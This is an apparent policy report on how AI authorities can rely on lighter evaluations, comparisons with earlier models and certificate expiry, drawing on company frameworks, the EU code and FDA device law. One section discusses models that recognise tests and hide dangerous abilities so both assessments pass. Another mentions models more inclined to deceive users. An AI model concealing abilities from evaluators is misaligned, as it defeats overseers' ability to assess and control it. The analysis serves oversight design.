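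Once the authority knows how far the lighter test could plausibly understate a model's score, it can lower the pass mark by that amount. If a model that solves half of the tasks would fail the full evaluation, and the lighter test might understate its score by 6 points, then the lighter test should pass only models that score below 44%. A model that scores 20% passes, and one that scores 47% goes on to the full evaluation. The lighter test can be fairly crude for models far from the pass mark.

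Some tests look for events that should never happen, such as a filter letting through a request for help with a weapon. The rule of three applies again. Kaur calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, implies a true rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a 520-prompt test would still find no harmful answers 59% of the time, and bringing that chance below 5% would take 2,995 prompts. If the true rate were 1 in 100, 299 prompts would be enough.

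So a short test can stand in for a long one on common failures but not on rare ones, and using a longer list of fixed prompts to find rare failures soon becomes impractical. In a full evaluation, finding them depends on skilled people who adapt their attacks, and Kaur warns against counting each of their attempts separately. An expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has run one trial. By that count, the two days of expert attacks in Model B's audit amount to perhaps two or three trials. Full evaluations can also include few trials of this kind, since the AI Security Institute reported that its red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once.

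### Two-stage testing at OpenAI and Google

AI companies already use short tests to decide whether to run longer ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, every covered model first goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with "indicative thresholds" that the company sets beforehand. "Deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside assessments, provide further evidence on whether the automated results are right.

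A model that stays below the indicative thresholds may never get a deep dive. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can conclude from the automated results that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action, although it can also ask for more research. A missed failure would occur at this decision. The framework calls for evaluations with "high precision and high recall" (recall is the catch rate) but sets no target for either. It also calls for periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests. If OpenAI published how often a deep dive overturned a clean automated result, an authority could directly estimate the missed-failure rate for at least one company's tests.

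OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, keeps the two stages and adds some caution. It notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level but can't establish that it has. That is how a screening test should work, because a model that can't do the easy parts of a cyberattack can't do the whole, while one that can do them may or may not be dangerous. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so with Astra, applying its strictest security rules before it had settled whether the model had reached the threshold.

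An authority could adopt the same rule and count an unclear result on the lighter assessment as a fail. This would raise the catch rate but require more full evaluations, as in the cautious row of the table.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would extend its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to the public. A clean automated result is probably less likely to be enough on its own than it was in 2025.

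Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", which leaves a safety buffer and is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, Google assesses it more closely, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response. Google may use lighter forms of the same tests to confirm that later versions of a model are still below the critical level.

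Google designed the buffer to allow for progress between assessments, but a buffer can also allow for what a light test misses, as the 44% pass mark does. It would then have to be at least as large as the loss that testers measured. Google may also reset the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but each increase lowers the catch rate, and the company raising the threshold also wants to release the model. An authority that relies on such a test should therefore ask for a record of every change and the evidence behind it.

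### How results change with effort

The size of the buffer depends on how much more a longer test would find. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured this mostly by varying the inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use on a task. Researchers count it in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest experiment. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) earlier results on hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five benchmarks and ran each task five times under each of two conditions. The models could submit answers repeatedly in both conditions, but learned whether an answer was right in only one.

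| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the experiment | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
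| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

How much a short test understates performance therefore depends on the subject and on the token budget at which the tester stops. HealthBench scores hardly changed when the budget grew several hundredfold, so a short test is nearly as good as a long one. The software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. Models also varied widely around the averages, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

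Part of the gain came from letting models submit more than once. Scores based on the best submission were 6 to 17 points higher than scores based on the first, depending on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, which overstates the benefit to a user who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. This matters less for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether the attack worked.

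Hacking is also the area where short tests miss the most capability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint tests with the security company Irregular, in which about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could push it past a danger threshold. Even 50 million may be too few for the newest models. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated company networks, the model's performance was still rising at a limit of 100 million tokens.

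AISI found that tasks that would take a skilled person longer also need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. It estimates a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, the best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A lighter audit that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would therefore understate such a model's horizon by a factor of about seven.

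Larger budgets don't always improve results. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) examined two models on hacking tasks and found that nearly all their successes came within 2.5 million tokens, so doubling the budget added almost nothing. *Beyond Success Rate* found that more spending helped on offensive tasks but did not meaningfully improve results on defensive ones, where an agent has to find the right evidence of an attack. According to AISI, extra budget rarely helped until late 2025 because models got stuck, but models since then can use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones, which partly reconciles these results.

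A short test that showed almost no loss against a long one on last year's models could lose a great deal on this year's. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally gained by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently. The loss should therefore be measured on models at least as capable as the one under review. Model B's developer could estimate it by cutting the records of Model A's full evaluation down to the length of the three-week audit, but the loss would probably be larger for Model B.

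AISI lists predicting large-budget results from small-budget ones, which would save testers a lot of money, as an open question. It is working on forecasting methods and on "minimum informative budgets" that show when a model has stopped solving new tasks. Success in its hacking tests rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so an evaluator could in principle extrapolate to larger budgets, but nobody should rely on the extrapolation far beyond the largest budget tested. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. This saves money on easy questions, but a precise score at a small budget does not by itself show how the model would perform at a larger one.

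Cost may not be a major obstacle for automated tests. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its hacking suite would cost around $3,600, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars for a low-level audit. An auditor who has only three weeks can still give the model a full token budget. Expert time is the scarce resource, so a lighter assessment that cuts tokens loses evidence and saves very little money.

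Budget is only one part of elicitation, and companies differ widely in what else they try. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about testing their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts, tools and versions that don't refuse, while the institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found a commitment to full elicitation in only 7 of 12 company policies. If a developer can't describe its elicitation, an authority has no way to estimate how much the developer's test missed.

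### Benchmarks and trials with people

For biological risk, the lighter test is often a benchmark and the fuller one is an uplift study. The AI Security Institute described automated tests as an indication of what red-teaming and uplift studies would find. Two studies from February 2026 suggest that these tests may overstate what people can actually do with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger and more realistic of the two studies. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus leading AI models without safety filters. The participants got safety training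 but no scientific instructions. Separate assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but chance could explain that difference. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Based on the transcripts, part of the reason for these results is that the models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

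The benchmarks had looked more alarming, since leading models already outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Novices also do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their average score on a coding task involving DNA fragments from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception was a long written virology test, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same.

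Here the benchmark indicated a danger that the trial didn't confirm. In screening terms that is a wrong fail, the less harmful kind of mistake. The result doesn't justify relaxing, though, because only nine people in the whole trial finished the sequence, too few to show that AI made no difference, and the models dated from mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because they test single tools while a real attacker might combine several.

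An authority can rely more safely on a low benchmark score than on a high one. If a model without refusals does poorly on well-designed biology questions even after serious elicitation, it probably can't give a novice much help in a laboratory. If it does well, only a trial can show whether it would help. Leading models now do well, so nearly all of them still need the fuller evaluation, and the benchmark saves very little testing. Model B's auditors couldn't rely even on a low score, because they put their biology questions to a version that refuses.

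### When the full evaluation is wrong too

A developer could fairly object that the full evaluation, which all of this treats as correct, is also unreliable. Its budgets are finite too, and OpenAI regards the abilities found in any one-time attempt to draw them out as a lower bound on what users may eventually get from a model. Current models often suspect they are being tested, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test may do so in the fifth month as well as in the first week. On this view, the authority is comparing two unreliable tests and penalising the shorter one for disagreeing with the longer one.

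Agreement between two tests can mean very little. Suppose some dangerous models recognise any test and behave well throughout, so they pass both assessments. The full evaluation could still fail 100 models out of 1,000, and the lighter one could still catch 80 of those and wrongly fail 5% of the safe models.

| | No models hide | 20 models hide | 100 models hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models, per 1,000 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
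| Dangerous share of those that pass the full evaluation | 0% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Measured missed-failure rate | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Dangerous share of those that pass the lighter assessment | 2.3% | 4.6% | 13.6% |

A model that fools both tests doesn't raise the measured missed-failure rate, because the two results agree. The tests could also share other errors that the rate misses, such as a faulty automatic grader or a threat that nobody thought of. A low missed-failure rate therefore means that the lighter assessment adds little danger beyond what the full evaluation already lets through, not that the models that pass are safe. An authority that publishes the rate should explain this difference.

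But in every column of the table, using the lighter assessment in place of the full evaluation lets through 20 dangerous models that the full evaluation would have stopped. When 100 others go undetected, those 20 are a smaller share of the dangerous models that get through, but they are just as dangerous. The table therefore doesn't support accepting the lighter assessment on the ground that the full one is also bad.

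Errors that the tests don't share make the lighter assessment look worse than it is. If the full evaluation wrongly fails 2% of the safe models at random, the lighter assessment will pass nearly all of those, and each will count against it as a missed failure. In the column with no hidden models, the measured rate would rise from 2.3% to about 4.2%. This is the stronger part of the developer's complaint, and the authority can check it by having two teams each run the full evaluation on the same few models. If the two runs often disagree, the authority can't reasonably expect the lighter assessment to agree with either run more often than the runs agree with each other.

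Longer testing does little to correct shared errors. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one way of behaving once it detects signs of a test, all of the results depend on that one decision, and more tests of the same kind add little. The positive control has the same weakness, because a reference model that doesn't hide its abilities will make the test look more effective than it is against a model that does. OpenAI's framework proposes finding an elicitation method that overcomes the hiding, or else assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true abilities.

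The authority can learn more from evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model. Extra training can bring out a concealed ability, as Taylor and colleagues found, and records of how a model behaved during ordinary work inside the company are harder for it to fake. Only an auditor with deep access can use either. For Model B, a good record of agreement between three-week audits and full evaluations could support the row on hacking if the auditors had used a version that doesn't refuse, but no such record could support the row on hidden abilities, where the two assessments might agree every time because both are wrong.

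## Relying on the evaluation of an earlier or similar model

Model B's audit left out loss of control and information security, so the developer relies on the full evaluation of Model A for those areas. The developer has to show that the two models are similar enough for Model A's results to apply to Model B. A missed-failure rate can't show this, because it compares two tests of the same model.

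The EU's code of practice has the most detailed rule in AI for relying on the evaluation of an earlier or similar model. Anthropic used a simpler rule until February 2026, and Illinois's SB 3444 contained a looser one. American medical-device law has allowed similar comparisons since 1976, and that experience shows how they go wrong.

### The European test

Under Appendix 2 of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), the developer first shows that the earlier model is a "safe reference model", then that the new one is "similarly safe or safer". Both judgments concern one risk at a time, so a new model can count as similarly safe on biological weapons but not on hacking.

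An earlier model can be the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

1. Its developer either put it on the market before the code's publication or took it through the code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the report to the Commission's AI Office.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, it assumes it only if the company has everything it would need to run the full assessment itself, including the weights.
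3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk from the model is unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. After working through the ways the harm could come about, the developer does not reasonably foresee any that differ materially from those for the reference model.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
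3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

The developer must also build in a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model and for measurement errors. The code gives no figure for this margin, for a negligible error or for a minor gain.

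The first condition for reference models makes a large concession to models that predate the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) came out on July 10, 2025, so a model released the day before can serve as a safe reference without ever being assessed under the code. Without this concession, there would have been no reference models at first. It matters less each month, since a new frontier model will seldom score below one from mid-2025, but a developer could still use it for a small, cheap model.

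The benchmark condition works only for tests on which a higher score means more danger, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes. On a test of how often the model refuses dangerous requests, a lower score means more danger, but a literal reader would count it in the new model's favour. An authority that borrows this wording should require that no score be *worse*.

If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because someone finds that it is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer of the similar model has six months to find another reference or do everything it skipped. The similar model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime. Six months seems generous if the reason is a newly discovered danger that both models share. However, the developer would have to update its report on the similar model if it had good reason to doubt that the risks were acceptable.

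### What the developer may skip

The comparison relieves the developer of five duties, on slightly different terms.

| Duty under the code | When the developer may skip it |
|---|---|
| Having qualified outside evaluators test the model | For each risk on which the model is similar |
| Giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model is similar |
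| Sending the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | If the model is similar on every risk identified |
| Publishing a summary of the report on the model | If the model is "similarly safe or safer" |
| Publishing a summary of the company's safety framework | If all the company's models are "similarly safe or safer" |

The last two entries don't specify whether the model has to be similar on every risk or only on some. "Every risk" is the sensible reading, since a summary covers all risks, but the drafters included that phrase in the six-month rule and omitted it here.

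The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, monitor the model after release and send the AI Office a report on it. The report must show how both models meet their conditions and explain why no outside evaluator took part. Separately, under the code, a developer need not repeat parts of a model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

The code also uses a cruder comparison to exempt some models from the security commitment. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

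### Whether the clause is a good idea

The best argument for the clause is that it directs effort to the most capable model. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains and releases three models together. For Anthropic these would be Opus, the largest, and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. Campos explains that if the company demonstrates Opus's safety and applies similar protections to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

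The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It usually calls for at least 20 business days per risk, so testing three models separately would take at least 240 days of evaluation-team time. Testing only Opus would take 80, plus a few days of benchmarks on the others. Most of the extra 160 days needed to test all three would go to models that are probably less dangerous.

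The number of models is also growing. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, the clause may be the main thing that keeps the code workable.

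These arguments are strongest when a company compares a smaller model with a larger one of the same generation. They are weaker when it compares a new model with last year's, because the new one is usually meant to be better. Even a smaller model can be riskier in some ways. It costs less to run, so a criminal can afford many more copies, and it may be worse at recognising a disguised request. The code's conditions cover these two risks only if the developer thinks of them.

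That dependence on the developer is the main weakness of the clause. Two of the three conditions for the new model depend on what the developer "reasonably foresees" or knows, so a company that looks less hard will find fewer differences. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) criticises the European regime more generally on this ground. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, she argues that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. Judging a new model "similar enough" is a decision of that kind. The developer's justification goes to the AI Office, but the clause removes the duty to publish the summary in which outsiders might have noticed the decision.

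The clause also excludes outside evaluators from the cases that depend most on the developer's judgment. An authority could fix this and keep most of the savings by having an outside evaluator check whether the models are as similar as the developer claims. Running the same benchmarks on both models and reading the developer's list of differences would take days rather than months.

The benchmark condition is the only one that requires a measurement, and a light benchmark can miss a real difference. Two models that both score 97% on an easy test may have very different scores on a hard one. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally benefited more from a large computing budget, so an old and a new model that score the same on a small budget may differ considerably on a larger one.

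Similar models can also carry different risks because of who uses them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have mostly considered ordinary public release, although trusted access programmes may materially change a model's biological risk. In these programmes, a company offers selected users fewer restrictions. If Model A went only to the public and the similar Model B also goes to a few hundred laboratories with the biology filters off, their benchmark scores will not reflect this difference. The conditions on new scenarios and changed safeguards should cover this case, but again the developer applies them.

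The Commission may soon learn how often companies use the clause. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 29, 2026, and that one set covered independent external evaluations. A company that had no such evaluation would presumably have to explain whether it was relying on a similar model.

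### Anthropic's rule and the Illinois exemption

Anthropic had a simpler way to decide whether a new model needed full testing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model first went through a "preliminary assessment", which established whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had a comprehensive one. Either of two findings was enough:

- The model did markedly better on automated tests in risky subjects. Anthropic defined this as a gain equal to at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.
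- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated since the comprehensive assessment. Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no better measure of how much these methods had improved.

If neither applied, no further testing was necessary, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order it anyway.

This rule was better than the European one in some respects. It used numbers, so two people applying it to the same model should usually agree. It also applied to existing models, so an unchanged model could need retesting because people had become better at drawing out its abilities. And it compared each new model with the last one to go through the whole process, which prevented a series of small gains from going unexamined.

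The rule still allowed a model's effective compute to grow almost fourfold without a comprehensive assessment, which could be enough to cross a danger threshold if the earlier model had been close to it. If a company's effective compute grows tenfold a year, though, a fourfold gain takes about seven months, so the six-month condition would apply first. The rule also measured only ability, so a model no more capable than its predecessor but more inclined to deceive its users would have passed the preliminary assessment. The European conditions at least mention a model's tendencies.

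The rule lasted until February 24, 2026, when a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available at the time. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significant extra risk, including any that carry out large-scale research on their own. The timing of the next analysis therefore depends on the calendar instead of a comparison between two models. Under the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. This is the European idea on a larger scale, and it has the same difficulty, since someone must decide whether a new model belongs in the category.

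SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability, set almost no conditions for relying on the evaluation of an earlier model. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would not have needed a safety protocol or a transparency report if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between its new model and one it had already evaluated in a way substantially similar to the one the bill set out.

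The exemption required no benchmark, written justification or notice to anyone. The earlier model had to have been evaluated, but the bill did not require a good result. A developer whose first model had done badly could in principle have released a second just like it without a new protocol or report. The developer would have kept its protection unless a court found, after the harm, that the release was reckless.

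### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on comparisons like these since 1976, when Congress brought medical devices under its control. Thousands of devices were already on sale, and demanding clinical trials for every new version of a catheter or an X-ray machine would have been impractical. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The FDA clears around 3,000 devices a year this way and approves a few dozen through the full route, premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

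The FDA decides on equivalence in steps, set out in its 2014 guidance:

1. It checks that the predicate is legally on the market. A device doesn't qualify if the FDA itself removed it or a court found it unlawful, but one that its maker withdrew voluntarily still can.
2. It checks that the two devices have the same intended use. If they don't, they are not equivalent.
3. It compares their technology, including materials, design and energy source. If these are the same, the devices are equivalent.
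4. If the technology differs, it considers whether the differences raise *different questions* of safety or effectiveness. A new device that could fail in a way the old one couldn't needs another route to market.
5. If the questions are the same, it examines the manufacturer's methods and data to see whether the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

The data in the last step usually come from laboratory tests. Fewer than 10% of submissions included clinical data, according to the guidance.

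The fourth step is the most useful one for AI because it separates a change of degree from a change of kind. If a new model completes slightly more hacking tasks than the old one, evaluators can assess the difference with more of the same tests. If the new model can also run for days without supervision, evaluators face a new question, which the old tests can't answer even if both models get similar results on them.

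A device cleared by comparison can be the predicate for the next, so the first step in the chain is the weak one. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the ancestry of one artificial hip, DePuy's ASR XL, through 95 devices over more than five decades. Both surfaces of its joint were metal, and some of its distant ancestors were metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but the chain began with devices that went on sale before 1976, when nobody had to prove that they were safe. Europe's code similarly accepts models released before July 2025 as a basis for comparison.

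The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the whole system in 2011. It concluded that clearance was not a finding that a device is safe and effective, because the original predicates had never been systematically assessed. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious injury or death. They found that 80 of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Most devices of any kind come through 510(k), the easier route, so it is unsurprising that most of the dangerous ones did too. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 127 devices with the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021 whose predicates they could identify, and found that 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a recall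 of the same class. Relative to matched devices, relying on such a predicate was associated with about six times the risk of a recall of that class. This is stronger evidence against evaluating devices by comparison with a predicate, because it suggests that faults in a predicate tend to reappear in later devices based on it.

Software that uses AI follows the same route. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicates of AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third descended directly from a device without AI, and in radiology the AI's task often changed between a device and its predicate. The study found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices, nearly all cleared through 510(k), and counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year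 of the FDA's decision, which suggests that more testing before release would have caught some of the faults.

Defenders of the route reply that its failures are rare. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Congress in 2011 that fewer than 1% of 510(k) submissions had led to a recall of the most serious class. He said most of those recalls came from problems that arose after a device went on sale, such as manufacturing errors, which even a very strict design review would have missed. Full trials would also delay small improvements, leaving patients with the older, worse version in the meantime. Defenders can also point out that premarket approval, the stricter route, accounts for a tiny share of new devices but 19% of the serious recalls in the Zuckerman figures. Devices that took that route were therefore recalled more often, though they are also the riskiest kinds.

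This reply is persuasive for hip implants and catheters. Surgeons notice when a joint fails, registries record the failures, and a manufacturer can recall the product before most patients are harmed. An AI authority has no comparable record of failures, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

The FDA has tried to shorten the chains. In 2018 it reported that almost a fifth of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and it has since encouraged manufacturers to choose newer ones with good safety records.

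Aviation shows how a comparison can fail when reviewers judge each change separately. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amended version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, so it concentrated on what was new. Larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down to compensate. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and the manuals did not tell pilots about the software. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the certification process had not adequately assessed how the changes worked together across the whole aircraft. An AI developer could make the same mistake by separately judging a new tool, a longer memory and a looser filter, since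 each may look harmless until the model has all three.

### From Model A to Model B

If the invented law had a clause like the European one, Model A would look like a good reference model, because it passed a full evaluation and its developer knows everything about it. The developer would then have to compare the two models on each risk.

The evaluator should test Model A and Model B side by side, with the same tools and computing budget, and without refusals. Comparing Model B's new scores with Model A's old ones would mix up differences between the models with changes in the testing. Suppose Model A solved 41% of a set of hacking tasks in its full evaluation nine months ago. With today's tools, it solves 50% and Model B solves 58%. Using Model A's old score would make the gap between the models 17 percentage points instead of 8.

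Model B scored 8 points higher than Model A, so it is not "similarly safe" on cyber risk unless the developer can show that the gain is too minor to matter. Model A's own score also rose by 9 points. The evaluators passed it thinking it could solve 41% of the tasks, but it can solve 50%. Even if Model B had also scored 50%, it would have matched a model whose pass was now in doubt. The developer should have to report when a comparison casts doubt on the reference model.

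| Risk | What the comparison finds | Whether Model A's result carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Model B solves 58% of the hacking tasks and Model A 50% | No |
| Biological | Both models get 72% of the biology questions right | Perhaps |
| Loss of control | Model B works unattended for days inside the company, which Model A never did | No |
| Information security | The company stores both models on the same computers under the same rules | Partly |

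Equal scores on the biological risk questions are encouraging, especially if Model A's evaluators ran an uplift study whose result could carry over to Model B. The authority should still find out whether the extra training included any biology, and whether the questions are hard enough to reveal a difference between two models at this level.

The developer most needs the earlier model's result when assessing loss of control, but relying on it is least justified there. Further training can change a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and light benchmarks mostly measure abilities. The company also uses the two models differently. Model B works unattended for days, which in the FDA's terms raises a different question of safety, so it fails the comparison regardless of its scores.

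Earlier findings about information security are more likely to carry over, because most of the evidence concerns the company rather than the model. If evaluators found nine months ago that staff followed the rules for protecting weights, and the same staff still work under the same rules, that finding is probably still useful. But Model B is more capable than Model A, so it is a more valuable target and may attract more skilled thieves. Protections that were adequate for Model A may not be adequate for Model B.

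The developer offered Model A's evaluation to fill two gaps in Model B's audit, but comparing the two models fills neither completely. The comparison helps a little with biological risk, which the audit had already covered, though weakly. A new team could reuse the old evaluation's tasks and threat scenarios, begin with the attacks that came closest to working, and spend most of its time on what the extra training changed. Model B would still need a full evaluation, but this would shorten it.

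### Small steps that add up

Suppose the authority is more lenient and accepts any model that is at most 5% more dangerous than its predecessor on some agreed measure. The developer releases five successors to Model A, each 5% more dangerous than the one before.

| Model | Increase over the previous model | Total increase over Model A |
|---|---|---|
| First successor | 5% | 5.0% |
| Second successor | 5% | 10.3% |
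| Third successor | 5% | 15.8% |
| Fourth successor | 5% | 21.6% |
| Fifth successor | 5% | 27.6% |

The increases multiply, so the total after *n* steps with a tolerance of *t* is (1 + *t*)ⁿ − 1. With a 5% tolerance, the total is about 28% after five steps, and the danger more than doubles after 15. If the authority would have refused a model 20% more dangerous than Model A, the fourth successor exceeds that limit, even though every comparison was accurate and every model passed. Drug researchers call this "biocreep". When each new drug in a series is tested against the last with its own non-inferiority margin, the latest can end up much worse than the original.

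Setting smaller tolerances is not a practical solution. To keep the total below 5% after five steps, each step would have to stay below about 1%, and benchmarks can't reliably detect a difference that small. The hacking comparison with 200 tasks, for example, had a standard error of nearly 2 points.

The better remedy is to compare every new model with the last one that had a full evaluation. The total difference can then never exceed 5%, however many models come in between. Anthropic's old rule worked this way. SB 3444 did too, though more loosely, because the reference had to be a model that the developer had evaluated. The FDA applies the same principle when a manufacturer modifies its own device. The manufacturer must compare each change with the version the FDA last cleared, and submit a new application once the changes together become significant. The FDA does not apply this principle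 to new devices, so a hip implant can be cleared through a series of comparisons involving 95 earlier devices.

The European code seems to bar a similar model from serving as the reference for another, but only by implication. A reference model released after July 10, 2025 must have "completed the full" assessment, and the code describes similar models as having skipped or reduced parts of it. But a developer could argue that an assessment with permitted exemptions is still complete. The AI Office could settle this with brief guidance.

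With a fixed reference, models will need full evaluation more often. In the example, the second successor is already 10% above Model A and would need a full evaluation. The authority can give developers more room by widening the tolerance, provided it bases the tolerance on how far Model A was from the danger line. Successors can differ a good deal from a model that passed comfortably, but a model that barely passed is a poor reference for anything more capable.

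## Deciding how long a certificate stays valid

Model B's certificate is valid for six months. In that time the developer could replace a filter, give the model new tools or release a different version under the same product name, and outsiders could find a better jailbreak. Even a perfect audit shows only what was true on the day of testing, so the authority has to decide how long afterwards it will rely on the result.

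### Good when issued, and still true

An expiry date addresses whether a result still describes the model, not whether the result was right in the first place.

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on this risk in May and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of evidence that arrived later, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

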